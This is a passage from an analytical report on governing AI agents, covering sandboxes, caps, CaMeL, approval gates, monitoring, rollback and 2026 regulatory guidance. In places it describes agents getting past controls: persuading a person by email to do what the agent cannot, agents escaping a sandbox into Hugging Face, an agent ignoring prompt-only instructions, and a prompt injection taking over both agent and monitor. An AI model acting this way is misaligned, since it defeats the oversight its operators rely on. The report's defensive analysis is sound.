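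An agent may also get around a restriction by using an action it is allowed to take. Shavit and colleagues give the example of an agent that emails a person and persuades them to do what the agent can't. An invoice agent that can't edit suppliers' bank details could still write to the clerk who can. Shavit and colleagues recommend restricting an agent's contact with the outside world to monitored channels and running it in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. But they doubted that existing sandboxes could contain very capable agents, and the Hugging Face breach confirmed their doubt.

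**Caps** limit how much an agent can do before a person checks its work. A cap can apply to the size of a payment, the number of records an agent changes or the time it runs. Shavit and colleagues suggest a time-out, after which the agent stops until someone reviews its work and lets it continue. Caps take little effort to set up, and they work even when nobody understands why the agent went wrong. But they have to cover totals as well as single actions. An agent that makes 800 payments a day under a cap of $10,000 per payment could lose $8 million daily. A cap also wouldn't stop an agent from sending a single email that contains a rival's prices.

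**Separating private data from outside text** addresses that kind of leak. In October 2025 Meta published its "Agents Rule of Two", which builds on Willison's "lethal trifecta". Under the rule, an unsupervised agent should have no more than two of three things within one session: input from untrusted sources, access to private data or sensitive systems, and the ability to change things or communicate with outsiders. A person should supervise any agent that needs all three.

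*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025), by researchers mostly at Google, describes a more technical form of separation called CaMeL. One model turns the user's request into a short program before it has seen any outside text, so an instruction injected through that text can't add a new step to the program. A second model, which has no tools, reads the outside text and fills in values such as a date or an amount. Ordinary software then tracks where each value came from and blocks any step that would send it somewhere the company's policy forbids.

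CaMeL addresses both integration and unpredictability, since it restricts where data can go and removes one source of unpredictable behaviour. In its developers' own tests, this reduced performance moderately, with the protected agent completing 77% of tasks compared with 84% for an unprotected one. Someone also has to write and update its policies. The main weakness is that outside text can still be false. CaMeL can stop the agent from following instructions in an invoice, but it cannot detect that the supplier never delivered the goods.

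### Approval gates

An approval gate addresses unpredictability because a person judges the action the agent proposes, so nobody has to predict it. However, reviewing actions takes staff time, and experiments support the concern that people will approve actions they should refuse.

Shavit and colleagues foresaw that reviewers could approve actions without properly considering them, and raised the idea of a minimum review time. More time alone won't help much if reviewers can't see the information they need. DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026) imagines a housing clerk who oversees software that ranks applicants. The clerk can change any placement but has 40 minutes for 200 names, or 12 seconds each, and can't see how the software produced its one-line reasons. Doubling the time would still leave the clerk without that information.

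Approval gates work best alongside a record that people can check later. Shavit and colleagues propose giving users a ledger of everything the agent has done, and say that actions reviewed only afterwards should be easier to reverse than actions that need approval. This division is practical because a wrong entry in the accounts can wait for the monthly check, while someone should approve a payment to a new supplier before the agent makes it.

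These proposals don't specify how far a company may relax its approval gates after an agent builds a good record. Some relaxation makes sense, but a good record is weaker evidence than it looks. If reviewers check 1,000 payments and correctly find nothing wrong, the company can be 95% confident only that fewer than about three in 1,000 are bad. That error rate may be acceptable for $50 refunds, but not for $200,000 payments.

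### Identifiers, monitoring and logs

Chan and colleagues define "visibility" as information about where, why, how and by whom agents are used, and they examine three ways to get it.

**Agent identifiers** let other people and systems recognize that they are dealing with an agent, and possibly which one. The identifier could be a short label attached to a request to a payment service. It could also link to an "agent card" that lists the underlying model, test results, past incidents, the agent's permissions and the people responsible for it. A bank could then refuse requests from agents that don't meet its security standards. Identifiers therefore help to control integration from the receiving end, which matters because the bank can't decide how the manufacturer sets up its agent.

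The people who most need to be identified have the strongest reasons to avoid it. An agent can avoid identification by skipping the official connection and operating a website as a person would. Shavit and colleagues expect criminals to forge identifiers and would require identifiers only for high-stakes dealings, such as financial transactions. A voluntary scheme would probably have missed the hobbyist whose agent attacked Scott Shambaugh, because he had deliberately made his set-up hard to trace.

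**Real-time monitoring** looks for problems while the agent is working. Chan and colleagues expect software to do most of it, because agents act too fast for people to follow. The software could flag a broken rule, a leak of sensitive data or an unusually large transaction, and the company hosting the agent could hold the transaction until it confirms the user's approval. Banks already do something similar when they suspect fraud. Monitoring can also reveal patterns across many agents, such as prices that move together because the agents are colluding.

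This is one of the better responses to unpredictability, but it only catches what someone can recognise at the time. False alarms are also a problem when bad actions are rare. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of out-of-scope acts and wrongly flags 1% of normal tasks. For the invoice agent, with 200,000 invoices and 20 out-of-scope acts a year, the monitor would raise 18 correct alerts and about 2,000 false ones. Staff would see only about eight alerts a working day, but just one in 112 would be real, so they would soon expect each alert to be false.

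A second AI model can monitor the agent, but Shavit and colleagues point out that using the same model for both jobs could double the running cost or more. A smaller model costs less but may miss things, and competing companies will be tempted to spend less on monitoring. The monitor can also share the agent's weaknesses. If the two models read the same malicious invoice, a prompt injection in it may take over both, and nobody will receive an alert. Simple checks that don't use a language model, such as a search for duplicate payments, avoid this problem.

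**Activity logs** help with harm that nobody can see at the time. Chan and colleagues describe an agent that finds, interviews and hires staff over a long period. Any bias in its decisions might become clear only after hundreds of hires, possibly at several companies, so the logs might have to outlast the agent. Logs also help investigators find out which instruction or tool led to an accident, although they don't prevent the first one.

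Shavit and colleagues warn that an agent asked afterwards to justify its actions is likely to invent an explanation, so logs should record what it did.

### The cost to privacy and the concentration of power

Chan and colleagues openly discuss the disadvantages of their own proposals. If an agent handles someone's email, shopping and banking, a log of its activity records much of that person's daily life. Agents may also be easier to monitor than people, because a few companies host most of them and a government could demand those companies' records.

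They suggest limiting both how detailed the records are and how many of them anyone can see. For example, a regulator could get statistics by default and names only after showing a compelling need. They compare this with US commodity markets, where the regulator collects identifying details about traders whose transactions exceed a certain size.

Keeping logs for a long time also conflicts with privacy. Some cloud providers offered business customers a "no logging" option, and Google's version kept records for only 72 hours. That may be long enough to investigate a duplicate payment, but not to find bias in two years of hiring. Real-time monitoring can work without keeping records, so it is more compatible with a "no logging" option.

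The risk of concentrating power is greatest with agents that people run themselves. To reach those agents, Chan and colleagues consider asking cloud companies to check large users, or asking banks and websites to refuse agents without a trusted identifier. Either could work, but a few cloud companies dominate the market, so monitoring their customers would come close to monitoring much of society. If important services accepted only agents from certified companies, people would have to accept those companies' terms, however intrusive.

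Chan and colleagues propose several ways to soften this. Free, open-source identifiers could let people avoid the large companies, much as the non-profit Let's Encrypt gives websites free security certificates. Requirements could apply only to high-risk services or to businesses above a certain size. Courts could take compliance into account when deciding liability, so that nobody would have to shut out agents without identifiers. They don't call for immediate adoption of any of these measures, and they want more research into the harms first. Their paper is therefore better support for trials than for a general duty to identify and log every agent.

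Visibility is also one of Kolt's three governance principles. The others are liability and inclusivity, which concerns whose interests agents should serve besides their users'. Kolt argues that these principles need new technical and legal infrastructure. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), by Chan, Wei and others, describes technical systems that this might include. Some would tie an agent's actions to a person or company. Others would give agents channels separate from human traffic, or let people report incidents and reverse an agent's actions. Much of this depends on wide adoption. For example, the first bank to support reversing agents' payments would gain little until other banks could honour the reversals.

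### Stopping and undoing

Shavit and colleagues want users to be able to stop an agent completely, or withdraw a single permission such as access to payments, at any time. Users should have the same control over any other agents it has started, and the agent should have no way to interfere. As a backup, the company that runs the agent or the data centre that hosts it should also be able to stop it, perhaps automatically when warning signs pass a threshold, as stock exchanges halt trading after a sharp fall.

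A mechanism for stopping an agent is the fallback for unpredictable behavior when every other check has failed, and it costs little to build. But it works only if someone is watching and willing to use it. OpenAI could have stopped its agents before they reached Hugging Face, but its staff decided not to.

Stopping an agent partway through a task can also cause problems. Shavit and colleagues give the example of an agent that is arranging a meeting for five people and is stopped after sending only two invitations. They suggest preparing a message in advance to tell those two people that the meeting may not happen. Fallbacks get harder to prepare as tasks get longer, and some might need a second agent to carry them out, which would add risks of its own.

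**Rollback** returns a system to an earlier state, usually from a saved copy. It works well for code and databases, and it makes integration less dangerous by making some otherwise permanent mistakes reversible. The company has to pay for storage and test that its copies work.

A rollback can't undo an action that has taken effect elsewhere. Restoring the manufacturer's email system won't remove a message from a rival's inbox. Sometimes a second action can compensate for the first. For example, a company can ask a supplier to return an overpayment, but the supplier has to cooperate.

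Linked agents make rollback harder. Suppose the manufacturer discovers a fault at three o'clock and restores its ledger to the noon version, but the bank made 40 payments in between. The restored ledger lists those invoices as unpaid, so the agent may pay them again. A second agent may also have ordered stock based on the faulty figures. Before restarting anything, the manufacturer has to compare its ledger with the bank's records and find out which other systems used the faulty figures. Limiting the number of connections from the start makes these checks much easier.

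People usually take over when an agent fails, but they may not keep up when many agents fail together. Shavit and colleagues describe a loan-approval chatbot that normally fails 1% of the time, with a few staff to handle those cases. If every copy fails at once, loan approvals stop. The invoice agent, which handles about 800 invoices a working day, has the same problem. If it refers 1% to clerks who need ten minutes for each, they have 80 minutes of work. If the agent is down, processing all 800 by hand takes 133 hours, or a full day's work for about 17 clerks.

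It's hard to justify paying 17 clerks to wait for a rare failure. But most invoices can wait a few days, so a small team could pay the urgent ones first. A hospital that relied on agents in the same way would need far more spare staff.

### Banning or registering autonomous agents

All the measures so far accept that someone will run the agent and try to make that safer. Others would restrict autonomy itself.

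Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), all then at Hugging Face, made the broadest case in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*. They argue that risks to people increase as people give up more control. Their scale runs from systems whose output has no effect on what a program does next to fully autonomous ones, which can write and run new code beyond any limits set in advance. They oppose developing systems at that last level. They cite a 1980 incident in which American warning computers falsely reported a large Soviet missile attack, and people checked other sources before anyone launched a response.

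A ban on fully autonomous agents would deal with unpredictability by keeping people in charge of what an agent may do. It would also remove the need to judge each use separately. However, it would rule out any useful work that only a fully autonomous agent could do, and the value of that work is hard to estimate because nobody has seen much of it yet.

The 1980 case is not typical, because the officers had other sensors to consult and good reason to doubt the alarm, while a clerk with 200 approvals to get through has neither advantage. The 2025 argument also depends on knowing where full autonomy begins. Coding agents already write and run new code every day, usually within limits, so whether they are "fully autonomous" depends on how well those limits hold, and OpenAI's agents found a way past theirs. The ban would therefore need a way to test containment. The fact that risk rises with autonomy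 also doesn't by itself show that the ban should start at the last level.

In their *Science* article, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues propose a narrower ban on the long-term planning agents that they think nobody can safely test. Because testing a finished system would come too late, they want governments to control the resources used to build it. Regulators would estimate how much computing power and other resources a dangerously capable planner would require, and developers would have to report systems and resources that could produce one. Governments would then prohibit developers from building such a planner.

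This follows from their argument, and it would leave the invoice agent alone. Its weak point is the estimate, because better training methods can produce the same ability with less computing power, so a threshold that works this year may be too high next year. A very low threshold would catch many harmless projects. Governments would also need to inspect private work closely, and a ban in one country could move the work to another.

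The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, proposes a registration system called an "autonomy passport" in its report *AI Agents: Governing Autonomy in the Digital Age* (Kwon, 2025). Before releasing an agent with advanced capabilities, such as handling money, controlling devices or running code, a company would enter it in a federal register. The entry would record what the agent can do, where it may operate, how the company tested it and whom to contact in an emergency. The government could suspend agents that proved dangerous. A qualified person would have to approve actions that could endanger life, move large sums or alter critical infrastructure.

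If the government also collected incident reports, registration could help reveal failures that are too rare for any single customer to notice a pattern. But a developer can't register permissions that its customers will choose later, and an entry would go out of date whenever a customer added a tool. So many agents run code that the register could also fill up with minor products.

If the government suspended an invoice agent that 5,000 companies used, all their accounts departments would lose it on the same day. The government would do less damage if it could withdraw one permission, such as paying new suppliers, than if it could only switch off the whole product.

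### Whether to wait for more evidence

Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose partners include large AI companies, recommends in *Preparing for AI Agent Governance* that policymakers gather evidence before they write prescriptive rules. It argues that nobody yet knows enough about how people will use agents or what the effects will be, and sets out 12 main research questions and 45 more detailed ones. In the meantime, it favours testbeds and regulatory sandboxes like the one run by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority.

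Waiting has advantages. A detailed rule written in 2023 might have required people to approve every action, and later experiments suggest that this would have led to many careless approvals. But trials depend on companies agreeing to take part, and Meta declined the one that the FCA suggested for Muse. Partnership on AI also based its advice partly on slow adoption, which it said gave policymakers time to prepare, but they now have less of that time.

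The UN's scientific panel describes a dilemma in which governments need good evidence to regulate well, but the evidence lags behind the technology, Le Poidevin reported for Reuters in July 2026. The panel also found that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks*. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told governments not to wait.

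The European Commission's scientific advisers and its ethics group took a firmer line than Partnership on AI in a joint statement on 16 November 2026. In the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, they argue that traditional guard rails are no longer enough and that the EU should not weaken its existing laws. They would let lower-risk uses move faster but require stronger testing, human oversight and safeguards for uses that are high-risk, highly autonomous or hard to reverse. They also want Europe to be able to evaluate AI systems without relying on the companies that make them.

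Reversibility is a sensible basis for the distinction because it determines how much harm a mistake does while everyone is still learning. If a company can undo its agent's errors, a regulator can watch for a year and then write a better rule, but if the errors are permanent, other people are left with the harm. "Highly autonomous" is harder to apply because someone still has to decide where "highly" starts.

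The two positions overlap. Partnership on AI accepts that agents need governing while their effects are uncertain, and the EU advisers ask for incident reports, independent evaluations and lessons from near misses, all of which produce evidence. The remaining disagreement is mostly about what companies may do while that evidence is being gathered. A duty to report serious incidents would be a good first rule on either view, because it puts little burden on companies and doesn't require anyone to know the right safeguards already. For irreversible actions with large effects on outsiders, the advisers have the stronger case.

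### A proportionate set for the invoice agent

The manufacturer can use the same reasoning to decide what its own agent needs. Suppose the agent can pay any account and acts out of scope 20 times a year, with the expected harm of $1.2 million estimated earlier. Assume 15 of these acts are small payments to listed suppliers that cost $2,000 each, and five are large payments that cost $234,000 each. Four of the large payments go to accounts not in the supplier database, as they might after a fraud.

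Assume also that 8,000 payments a year are large enough to need approval, that a proper review takes five minutes, that a reviewer's time costs $40 an hour, and that a reviewer catches 60% of bad payments, close to the rate in Yan's experiment.

| Arrangement | Expected harm per year | Cost of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| No limits or reviews | $1,200,000 | None |
| One reviewer for large payments | $498,000 | $26,700 |
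| Two reviewers for large payments | $217,200 | $53,300 |
| Payment service refuses unlisted accounts | $264,000 | None |
| Refusal of unlisted accounts and one reviewer | $123,600 | $26,700 |

The figures are invented, but they show why limits on what an agent can reach should usually come first. Refusing payments to unlisted accounts gives more protection than one reviewer and only requires keeping the list accurate. Adding a reviewer is still well worth the money. The row for two reviewers is probably too optimistic because it depends on their mistakes being independent, and two people who read the same misleading summary may both approve the payment.

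This works only if the list is trustworthy, so the agent should not have permission to change it, and a clerk should confirm new bank details by phoning a number the company already has. A daily cap on total payments would limit the damage if a bad payment still got through.

Email needs a different arrangement. One model could read incoming messages and extract only the supplier's name, the invoice number and the amount, without access to contracts or outgoing mail. The part of the agent that can see contracts would receive only those values, not the message. This would make it much harder for someone to use an invoice to extract a rival's prices. But the agent could not follow up an unusual explanation in an email, so a clerk would have to handle more of the odd cases. Replies could come from fixed templates, and a person could approve anything else.

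The agent should have its own identity. The log needs to include the inputs to each tool call and the version of the policy the agent used, but it doesn't need full copies of every supplier's correspondence. Simple software can flag duplicate payments and sudden changes in amount. The evening payment queue gives staff time to act on those alerts. Any clerk on duty should be able to freeze the queue without asking a manager.

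Suppliers also need a way to report problems. If the agent wrongly withholds a payment, the supplier may notice first, and emailing the same agent may not resolve the error. Giving suppliers a named person to call would cost very little.

Most of these measures would be excessive for an agent that only drafts payments for a clerk to send and has an expected harm of $400 a year. Restricted permissions and a basic log would be enough, as long as the company recalculates the expected harm before letting the agent make payments itself.

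## Rules and guidance that governments have written for agents

If the manufacturer were in Singapore, it could take most of that plan from official guidance, but it would face no penalty for ignoring the guidance. Most of what governments have written specifically for agents is advice, work on technical standards, or proposals that no legislature has passed.

### Singapore's framework

Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development, announced IMDA's framework at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 22 January 2026. According to her ministry's launch statement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), the framework was the first in the world to include a comprehensive guide for companies that deploy agents. It covers any organisation that wants to use an agent, whether it builds the agent or buys it. IMDA phrases its advice as things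 organisations "should consider" and attaches no penalties.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) includes both integration and unpredictability among the reasons for its guidance on agents. It regards the underlying risks as familiar, since agents inherit the flaws of ordinary software and of language models, but agents can also change other systems and are harder to predict.

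IMDA warns that the number of possible outcomes grows exponentially when several agents work together, so testing each agent alone can't show how the group will behave. If three agents processing a payment each choose among four responses in every round, there are more than a billion possible sequences (64^5) after five rounds. This count may overstate the problem, because most of the sequences might end in the same correct payment, but nobody could test them all to find out.

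IMDA notes that a fixed workflow is sometimes a better choice than an agent. The manufacturer's monthly rent, for example, is always the same sum to the same landlord, so it needs only a standing order.

IMDA published a revised version on 20 May, after feedback from more than 60 companies. The revision added two risk factors: the complexity of the whole system, and how little a company can see of an agent that someone else built or runs. It also put more emphasis on limits enforced by software than on instructions in a prompt. In a case study on OpenClaw, the software behind the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh, IMDA warns that an agent may bypass such instructions or "forget" them. Something very similar happened at Replit, where the order to ask first existed only as text.

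The same case study advises companies to keep OpenClaw off people's main computers, give the agent its own accounts, and avoid leaving it unsupervised for long periods. The operator of MJ Rathbun had already taken the first two precautions, which protected him, but not the third, which might have protected Shambaugh. Any guidance that relies on the deployer's self-interest gives deployers little reason to take precautions that mainly protect other people.

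IMDA recommends requiring approval for unusual actions as well as irreversible ones. Its example is an agent that picks a delivery route twice as long as the median. The manufacturer could hold for approval any invoice more than double the supplier's usual amount. This would catch some errors that nobody had thought to list, though a fraudster who knew the rule could avoid the check by asking for slightly less.

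For high-risk actions, a company can require the approver to write down a reason before deciding. IMDA also suggests monitoring how often approvers overrule the agent and how quickly they respond. As the study of code reviewers showed, a falling refusal rate is hard to interpret on its own, and response times help. A clerk who approves a payment in four seconds hasn't compared it with the purchase order, although a two-minute response may only mean that the clerk was interrupted.

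One of the companies that contributed case studies shows how hard it is to judge what is reversible. Dayos, which sells business automation, scored its internal IT requests on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically check each step:

| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | Act once the person who made the request confirms; a reviewer audits a selection every two weeks |
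| 30% | Diagnosing failed connections between systems | Propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 10% | Security changes, releases of live software | Nothing |

Dayos treats everything in the top row as fully reversible. But if the agent mistakenly gives someone access to a confidential folder, an engineer who withdraws the access two weeks later can't undo what that person has already read. The person who confirms the agent's proposal is also the person who wanted the access. A company that sorts actions by reversibility needs to consider whether it can reverse an action's consequences as well as the changed setting.

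MSD, a drug company with 75,000 employees, is stricter about connections. By default, agents built into a supplier's product may work only within that product, because the supplier probably hasn't tested them across other companies' systems. No law written for agents required this limit. MSD set it for its own reasons, which supports the view that companies will often limit integration without new rules.

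IMDA acknowledges that its advice on identity is ahead of the available technology. Its rule of thumb is that people shouldn't give an agent permissions they lack themselves. This is hard to apply when a clerk and a finance manager with different permissions use the same invoice agent. The safe approach is to limit the agent to the permissions of whoever gave it the task, but then its permissions have to change from one task to the next. Most current systems fix permissions in advance, and they work even less well when an agent starts other agents to help it.

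### China and the United States

Other governments have been at least as interested in promoting the use of agents as in restraining them. On 8 May 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the state planning commission and the industry ministry jointly issued a policy document on agents, as described in the Administration's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026). They want to foster the orderly growth of agents as part of "AI plus", a national drive to use AI across the economy, according to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026).

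The University of Hong Kong's note *智能体规范应用与创新发展实施意见- Chinese AI Agents Guidelines* (2026) contrasts China's top-down approach with Singapore's bottom-up one. It counts 19 priority uses in the Chinese guidelines, in sectors that include healthcare, the courts, education and banking. The EU's AI Act treats certain uses in education and justice as high-risk, while the Chinese list gives priority to using agents in both sectors. The two lists don't contradict each other, because a sector can be both promising and dangerous.

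*China to Promote Innovative Development of AI Agents* (Tang, 2026), an article in the state-run Science and Technology Daily, presents integration mostly as a benefit. It describes agents' deepening integration with online and physical systems as transforming work and daily life.

"Opinions" of this kind direct officials and cannot create fines, because under Chinese law only statutes, regulations and formal rules can set administrative penalties. But officials have other powers over agent companies. Just over two weeks earlier, the office that reviews foreign investment had blocked a foreign takeover of Manus, a Chinese-founded agent company, and ordered the parties to unwind the deal. *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*, a commentary on the opinions, takes the decision as a sign that Beijing now considers agents strategically sensitive. It also cites the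 State Council's plan to speed up AI legislation in 2026, so binding rules may follow.

NIST, the US standards agency, announced its AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026 to address a lack of integration. In *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, the agency argues that agents' usefulness depends on how well they can work with outside systems and internal data. It is concerned that incompatible products and doubts about reliability will slow adoption.

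NIST plans to support industry-led standards, open-source protocols (shared rules for how programs communicate), and research into agent security and identity. It asked for comments on agent security by 9 March and on identity and authorisation by 2 April, and planned meetings from April about what keeps particular industries from adopting AI. Any guidelines will be voluntary, according to NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026).

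Better connections could make oversight harder. If a common protocol made it easy to connect the invoice agent to 12 systems instead of six, the number of pairs of systems to check would rise from 15 to 66. A flaw in the protocol would also affect all its users at once.

But common standards could solve problems that no company can solve alone, such as giving agents a single way to prove to any bank whom they act for. NIST also wants to develop security evaluations that help buyers compare products, which would be useful because most agents have no published safety evaluation. The initiative's effect on safety will depend largely on whether its work on identifying agents keeps pace with its work on connecting them.

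### Banks

Financial regulators have been more specific. *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports a survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance. In it, 52% of financial-sector respondents said they were using agents, though more than half of those were only running pilots.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions, but its decisions are not legally binding (FSB, 2026). On 10 June 2026, it published a draft of *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, with 12 practices for financial institutions: four on governing AI across the whole organisation, six on managing its risks from development to use, and two on cyber-security and outside suppliers. The FSB strongly encouraged boards and senior managers to refer to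 the practices but did not intend to set an international standard.

For agents, the Financial Stability Board's (FSB) draft proposed clear boundaries and human approval of high-risk actions, such as transactions above a certain size. According to Khaleej Times, the FSB was concerned that an agent could stray from a firm's intentions before staff noticed or could step in. The GFMA (2026), which represents large financial firms, responded in July by asking the FSB to keep the practices technology-neutral and avoid prescribing details.

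The FSB's final version of 15 October stayed non-prescriptive but went further on agents. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, a Reuters report, says that firms should now set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask a person, and that more intensive oversight is "critical" for higher-risk uses. The FSB attributed the changes to feedback, financial firms' growing interest in agents, and agents' distinct risks. The Hugging Face breach had happened in the meantime and added to policymakers' concern, but the FSB didn't name it as a reason.

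The FSB's stated reasons include both premises of the argument for stricter rules, integration and unpredictability. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes the final text as warning that highly autonomous agents "may act unpredictably or outside intended boundaries". This could disrupt connected systems, among other effects. The FSB adds that an agent's abilities can change when it gains new tools or receives new prompts, so a bank that assesses an agent only once may soon be relying on an outdated assessment.

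In June the FSB suggested that firms could adapt their staff controls to agents and treat them as "synthetic employees". By October it had dropped the idea, because agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways.

The comparison with employees was useful in some ways, because a new clerk gets a login, a spending limit and a manager, and an agent needs all three. But a bank also relies on things like a clerk's common sense and her fear of losing her job. If the bank tells her to clear the backlog of customer complaints by Friday, she knows without being told that she shouldn't close them all unread. The FSB was right to drop the label, provided banks keep the logins, limits and managers for agents.

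According to InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026), a Greek report on the FSB's final text, how closely people should supervise a system depends on the importance and risk of its use and on its autonomy, complexity and explainability. Firms should choose a more explainable system where feasible, or consider other controls to compensate. Language models' explanations are unreliable, so firms using agents that run on them will have to rely mainly on other controls.

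The drawback of this flexibility is that one bank could require approval for payments above $10,000 and another only for those above $1 million, and both could say they had set risk-based triggers. A supervisor that oversees many banks can compare their thresholds, so how serious this problem is depends largely on whether supervisors ask for them.

On 4 November 2026, the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, gave its examiners a framework for AI agents. Under it, examiners weigh the consequences of an agent's actions and how autonomously it acts. The OCC created no new duties or separate risk category.

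Consequence and autonomy roughly match two parts of the expected-harm formula, how much harm a bad act would do and how likely it is. An agent that answers staff questions about holiday rules unattended has high autonomy but does little damage if it's wrong. An agent that recommends large loans could do a lot of damage, but a loan officer makes the decision. Examiners can spend most of their time on agents that score high on both factors, such as one that moves customers' money unattended.

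An examiner who considered only consequence and autonomy would miss the formula's third part, the number of tasks, which matters most when many banks use the same agent. But having no separate category for agents avoids an argument over what counts as one, and it leaves the bank responsible under duties it already knows.

### Shopping agents

The European Commission's Digital Fairness Act, proposed on 11 November 2026, would go beyond guidance. Article 26 would let consumers choose how often a buying agent must check with them, and would require their confirmation where there is a conflict of interest.

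People are not very good at making the first kind of choice. In Yan's experiment, those who set rules for their agent chose to be asked about nearly everything, then approved most of the excessive actions. A consumer who chooses never to be asked gives up even that check. The choice still has value, because people differ in how much risk they will accept to save time, but it isn't strong protection against a bad purchase.

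The confirmation for conflicts of interest looks more useful. Suppose the company behind an agent earns a commission from one of two shops that sell the same kettle. The agent may work perfectly and predictably and still choose that shop when it charges more. Kolt described this problem of loyalty, and neither better testing nor tighter permissions would fix it. The confirmation will help only if it tells consumers why the agent is asking, which here means mentioning the commission.

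The proposal binds nobody until the European Parliament and the member states' governments agree on a text. It protects consumers, so it would not apply to the manufacturer's invoice agent. In the United States, Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act is also only a draft and would have to pass both houses of Congress to become law.

### Reporting what went wrong

In October 2026 the British government set out a plan to consider the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British organisation that researches data and AI, criticised the plan because it places no obligation on developers.

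Voluntary reporting can work for near misses. American pilots have been able to report them confidentially to NASA since 1976, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report within ten days. This gives pilots a reason to share information that the public would otherwise never have. Aircraft operators are still required to report accidents.

Reports can be useful even if companies don't report every incident. In the example of the vendor whose agent serves 5,000 companies, the agent acts out of scope about 1,000 times a year in total. If the companies report only one in 20 of these acts, the government still receives about 50 reports on the same product, which is plenty to reveal a pattern. It couldn't use them to calculate how often the agent acts out of scope, because the 950 unreported acts are probably not a random selection.

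The institute's criticism is strongest for serious incidents, because developers have the most to lose from reporting those. Hugging Face announced the July breach itself, but the next victim may not notice or may prefer to keep quiet. A duty to report isn't enough on its own either, as the unreported RubyGems incident shows. Someone must be able to detect missing reports, for example by comparing developers' reports with those from the companies their agents have harmed.

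### The instruments side by side

| Instrument | What triggers it | Who should do what | Legal force | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDA's framework, January 2026 | Deploying an agent | Deployers: limit access, name responsible people, set approval gates, test and monitor | Guidance | Integration and unpredictability |
| NIST's initiative, February 2026 | Nothing; it supports work on standards | Industry and researchers: develop standards, protocols and identity systems | Voluntary | Adoption, security and too little interoperability |
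| China's implementation opinions, May 2026 | Agents in general, with 19 priority uses | Officials and industry: promote agents and standardise their use | Government policy | Orderly growth |
| FSB's sound practices, final version October 2026 | Use of AI by a financial institution | Financial firms: set risk-based triggers for approval and supervise riskier uses more closely | Non-binding | Integration and unpredictability |
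| British incident plan, October 2026 | Serious incidents and near misses | Government: consider a reporting system | No duty on developers | Information about failures |
| OCC's examiner framework, November 2026 | Use of agents by a supervised bank | Examiners: weigh consequence and autonomy | No new duties | Consequence and autonomy |
| EU's Digital Fairness Act, Article 26, November 2026 | An agent that buys for a consumer | Consumers choose when the agent asks; confirmation for conflicts of interest | Proposal | Consumer choice and loyalty |

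The instruments are most alike in matching supervision to risk. IMDA and the FSB both want people to approve the riskiest actions, and the OCC directs examiners' attention to the most consequential and autonomous systems. None of the instruments would require a person to approve every action, and IMDA calls continuous oversight of all agents' work impractical at scale. This is consistent with the calculations about approvals and the experiments on people who had to give them.

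Governments agree less about how connected agents should be. Singapore advises companies to give each agent as little access as possible, while NIST wants agents to be able to work across more systems. A company could follow both by using standard connections and granting few of them, but companies will usually face commercial pressure to grant more.

A national regulator and an international board, the FSB, both accept the two premises, which shows that concern about agents has spread well beyond academics and campaigners. Their agreement isn't separate evidence that the premises are true, since both bodies worked largely from companies' comments and earlier publications. Their choice of guidance may be more informative, because both concluded that agents need extra oversight but neither called for a law specific to agents. The FSB, however, has no power to make such a law.

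None of the seven gives a company a new legal duty today. This is partly deliberate, because guidance can be changed quickly. IMDA revised its framework within four months, and the FSB dropped its comparison of agents to "synthetic employees" about as quickly. If legislators had written that comparison into a statute, banks might have had to follow it for years.

Guidance can also have legal effects without being law. A supervisor can ask a bank why it departed from the FSB's practices, and a court deciding whether the manufacturer was negligent could consider what IMDA recommended. A large customer could write the same recommendations into a contract. The manufacturer also has a reason to follow advice that keeps its money safe.

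An organization has less reason to follow advice that mainly protects other people. Hobbyists have little contact with supervisors or large customers, so they may never feel any pressure to follow it. Non-binding guidance is therefore weakest where agents can harm outsiders, and the argument for a binding rule is strongest in those cases.

### Whether any of it works

No government has yet shown that its rules or guidance reduce harm. Most of these documents are less than a year old, and two are only plans or proposals. The closest evidence comes from case studies that companies contributed to Singapore's framework, but these don't measure harm. Dayos, for example, reports that it replaced its old ticketing software in 45 days and saves $121,000 a year in licence fees, but not how many of the agent's mistakes its tiers prevented. Companies whose controls failed are also unlikely to volunteer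 a case study.

A proper evaluation would be slow if it only counted bad outcomes. Suppose new guidance halves the rate of out-of-scope acts, from one in 10,000 tasks to one in 20,000. To have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement with the usual statistical test, a researcher would need about 460,000 tasks from before the change and another 460,000 from after it. At 200,000 invoices a year, the manufacturer would need more than two years of records on each side. Its vendor would probably have replaced the model several times by then, so nobody could tell whether the guidance or the new model had caused the improvement.

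By pooling their data, five similar companies could collect the same records in about six months on each side. They would also have to notice all of their agents' out-of-scope acts, including those that did no visible damage.

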